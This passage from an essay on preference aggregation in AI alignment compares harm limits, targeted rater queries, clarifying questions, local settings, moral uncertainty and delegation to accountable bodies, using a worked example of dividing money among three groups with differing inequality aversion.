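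Wojtowicz and colleagues also let developers set limits on harm. One version requires that nobody ends up worse off than if the model chose at random. C is the only option that passes this test for all three groups. Another version guarantees everyone some fraction of the best result they could have had. If each group must get at least 85 percent of what it thinks its favourite is worth, C is again the only option that passes. At 80 percent B also passes, and at 90 percent no option does. Mathematically, such a limit gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it, and just enough to prevent that, so a developer who sets the limit is in effect choosing a level of inequality aversion.

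The limits above protect the three groups, who hold opinions about the division, but not the recipient who would get £10 under A. Guaranteeing every recipient at least £12 would rule out A, and guaranteeing at least £16 would leave only B, whatever the groups thought.

The researchers tested these rules on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, maximising total welfare, ordinary training and the random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random choices would have. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered average welfare, and protecting a small number of people accounted for most of the drop. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features should count in someone's favour but disagreed about how much, which leaves more room for compromise. All of these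 results assume that simple weighted sums of features describe people's preferences. An egalitarian who wants each recipient to get one good doesn't fit that description unless the sum includes a feature for it.

### Deciding whom to ask, and how much

Human ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly ask people about some comparisons and use an AI system to predict their answers to the rest. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that directs questions to the people whose views the AI predicts poorly, or to a group that the developers consider especially important.

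In tests with invented user profiles, asking for true preferences in 20 percent of comparisons achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement from asking in all of them. When one group, a tenth of the population, was given double weight, with no extra concern for people whose views the AI guessed badly, it received more than a third of the questions. That group's data became 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate, and the average became slightly worse. But after training, the choice of priorities made hardly any difference, at most 0.13 points in the two regions the researchers checked.

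This approach would help in the example if the AI guessed wrongly about one of the groups. Mistaking the second group's ε of 1 for 0 would move the median from C to A, so it would be worth asking that group a few questions. Mistaking the third group's 5 for 2 wouldn't affect the median. Once the designers know every group's view accurately, however, the method can't help them choose between the options. It also restarts the regress, because its formula for sharing out questions is the isoelastic function, which itself requires a choice of ε. The researchers themselves chose the inequality-averse setting, which corresponds to an ε of 6, higher than that of any group in the example.

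A similar choice arises when an assistant deals with one user at a time. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies how many questions an AI system should ask before it starts a task. Answering each question takes the user some effort, but if the system asks none, it will assume she has the majority's tastes. Suppose a task has ten details, each worth one point if the system gets it right, and 95 percent of users want the opposite of what the other 5 percent want on every detail. If the system asks nothing, the majority get 10 points and the rest get none, for an average of 9.5. If it asks about one detail, it can infer the others, and every user gets 9 points after losing one for the effort of answering. A designer who wants the highest average would therefore have the system ask nothing, while one who cares about the worst-off user would have it ask the question.

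### Letting each place decide for itself

If the three groups live in different towns and each town divides its own money, nobody has to compromise. The first town can use A, the second C and the third B. Developers could similarly give a general-purpose model several settings. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that sort raters into groups and train a separate scoring function for each. Demographics predict views of fairness poorly, so it would be better to sort people by their answers.

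Local settings work well when the people who choose the rule also live with it. They work less well for recipients. The poorer recipient gets £10 in the first town and £18 in the third, only because the neighbours' views differ, and she might reasonably object that she never agreed to their ε. Each town will also have minorities who disagree with its rule, so it still needs a way to reach a decision, and a programme that covers more than one town must again find one rule for people who disagree.

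For these reasons, local settings are better suited to sharing out overtime in a workplace than to treating a serious illness. A country could also set a national minimum for every recipient and leave choices above it to each area. In the example, a national minimum of £12 would rule out A for the first town, which would then choose C.

### Treating disagreement as moral uncertainty

All the proposals above treat the groups' values of ε as preferences to be balanced. A designer could treat them as rival answers to a moral question instead. She doesn't know which answer is correct, so she gives each a probability of one third and picks the option with the highest expected moral value.

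The three views measure value on different scales. If she averages the raw isoelastic scores, the winner can depend on the unit of money, even when the options and the moral views stay the same. With amounts in pounds, the first group's scores are by far the largest. They are 50, 42 and 47 for A, B and C, while the third group's are all close to zero, so A wins. With the same amounts in hundreds of pounds, the third group's scores become about −2,510, −314 and −518, which outweigh the other groups' scores, so B wins.

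Equally distributed equivalents avoid this by expressing every view's valuations in pounds. Averaged across the three views, C is worth £21.0, B £20.6 and A £19.0. But using pounds is again a choice of scale, and averaging isn't the only defensible way to handle uncertainty. A cautious designer might prefer B because it is worth between £20 and £21 on every view, so she could not be badly wrong.

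It is also unclear where the probabilities should come from. The share of people who hold a view is at best weak evidence that the view is correct. If half of the third group changed their minds, that would be a good reason to recount the votes, but it might not be a reason to think differently about justice. Moral uncertainty is a sensible way for one conscientious official to think through a decision, but using it to settle a dispute between citizens has the drawback of replacing their votes with the official's own probabilities.

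### Returning the choice to an accountable body

Each of these methods requires a person to set something, such as the measure of satisfaction, the limit on harm or the probabilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates power in whoever sets its weights and limits. They reply that ordinary training already involves such choices but hides them. They leave open who should make these choices.

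A designer can hand the decision to a body that already has the authority to make it, such as a health ministry, a hospital board or an elected council. The AI system would then calculate what the body needs to know. In the example, it would list the three options, show which groups object to each and how strongly, and report that C is best at any ε from 0.44 to 1.9. Reporting this range could avoid a lot of argument, since members who favour an ε of 0.5, 1 or 1.3 would all choose C.

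The body will often be divided itself and will then vote, so the result will again tend to be a median, this time of its members' views. But the members' names are on the decision, they have to give reasons, and those who lose know whom to complain to and when they can try again. Koster and colleagues had something like this in mind when they offered their AI-designed rule to elected representatives as a proposal.

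For weekly rankings like SAHELI's, the body would have to approve a rule in advance and review its results at fixed intervals. It should also agree on how it will vote before anyone calculates which option each method favours. Otherwise, members could argue for whichever method favours the option they want, such as the mean for B or scores in pounds for A.
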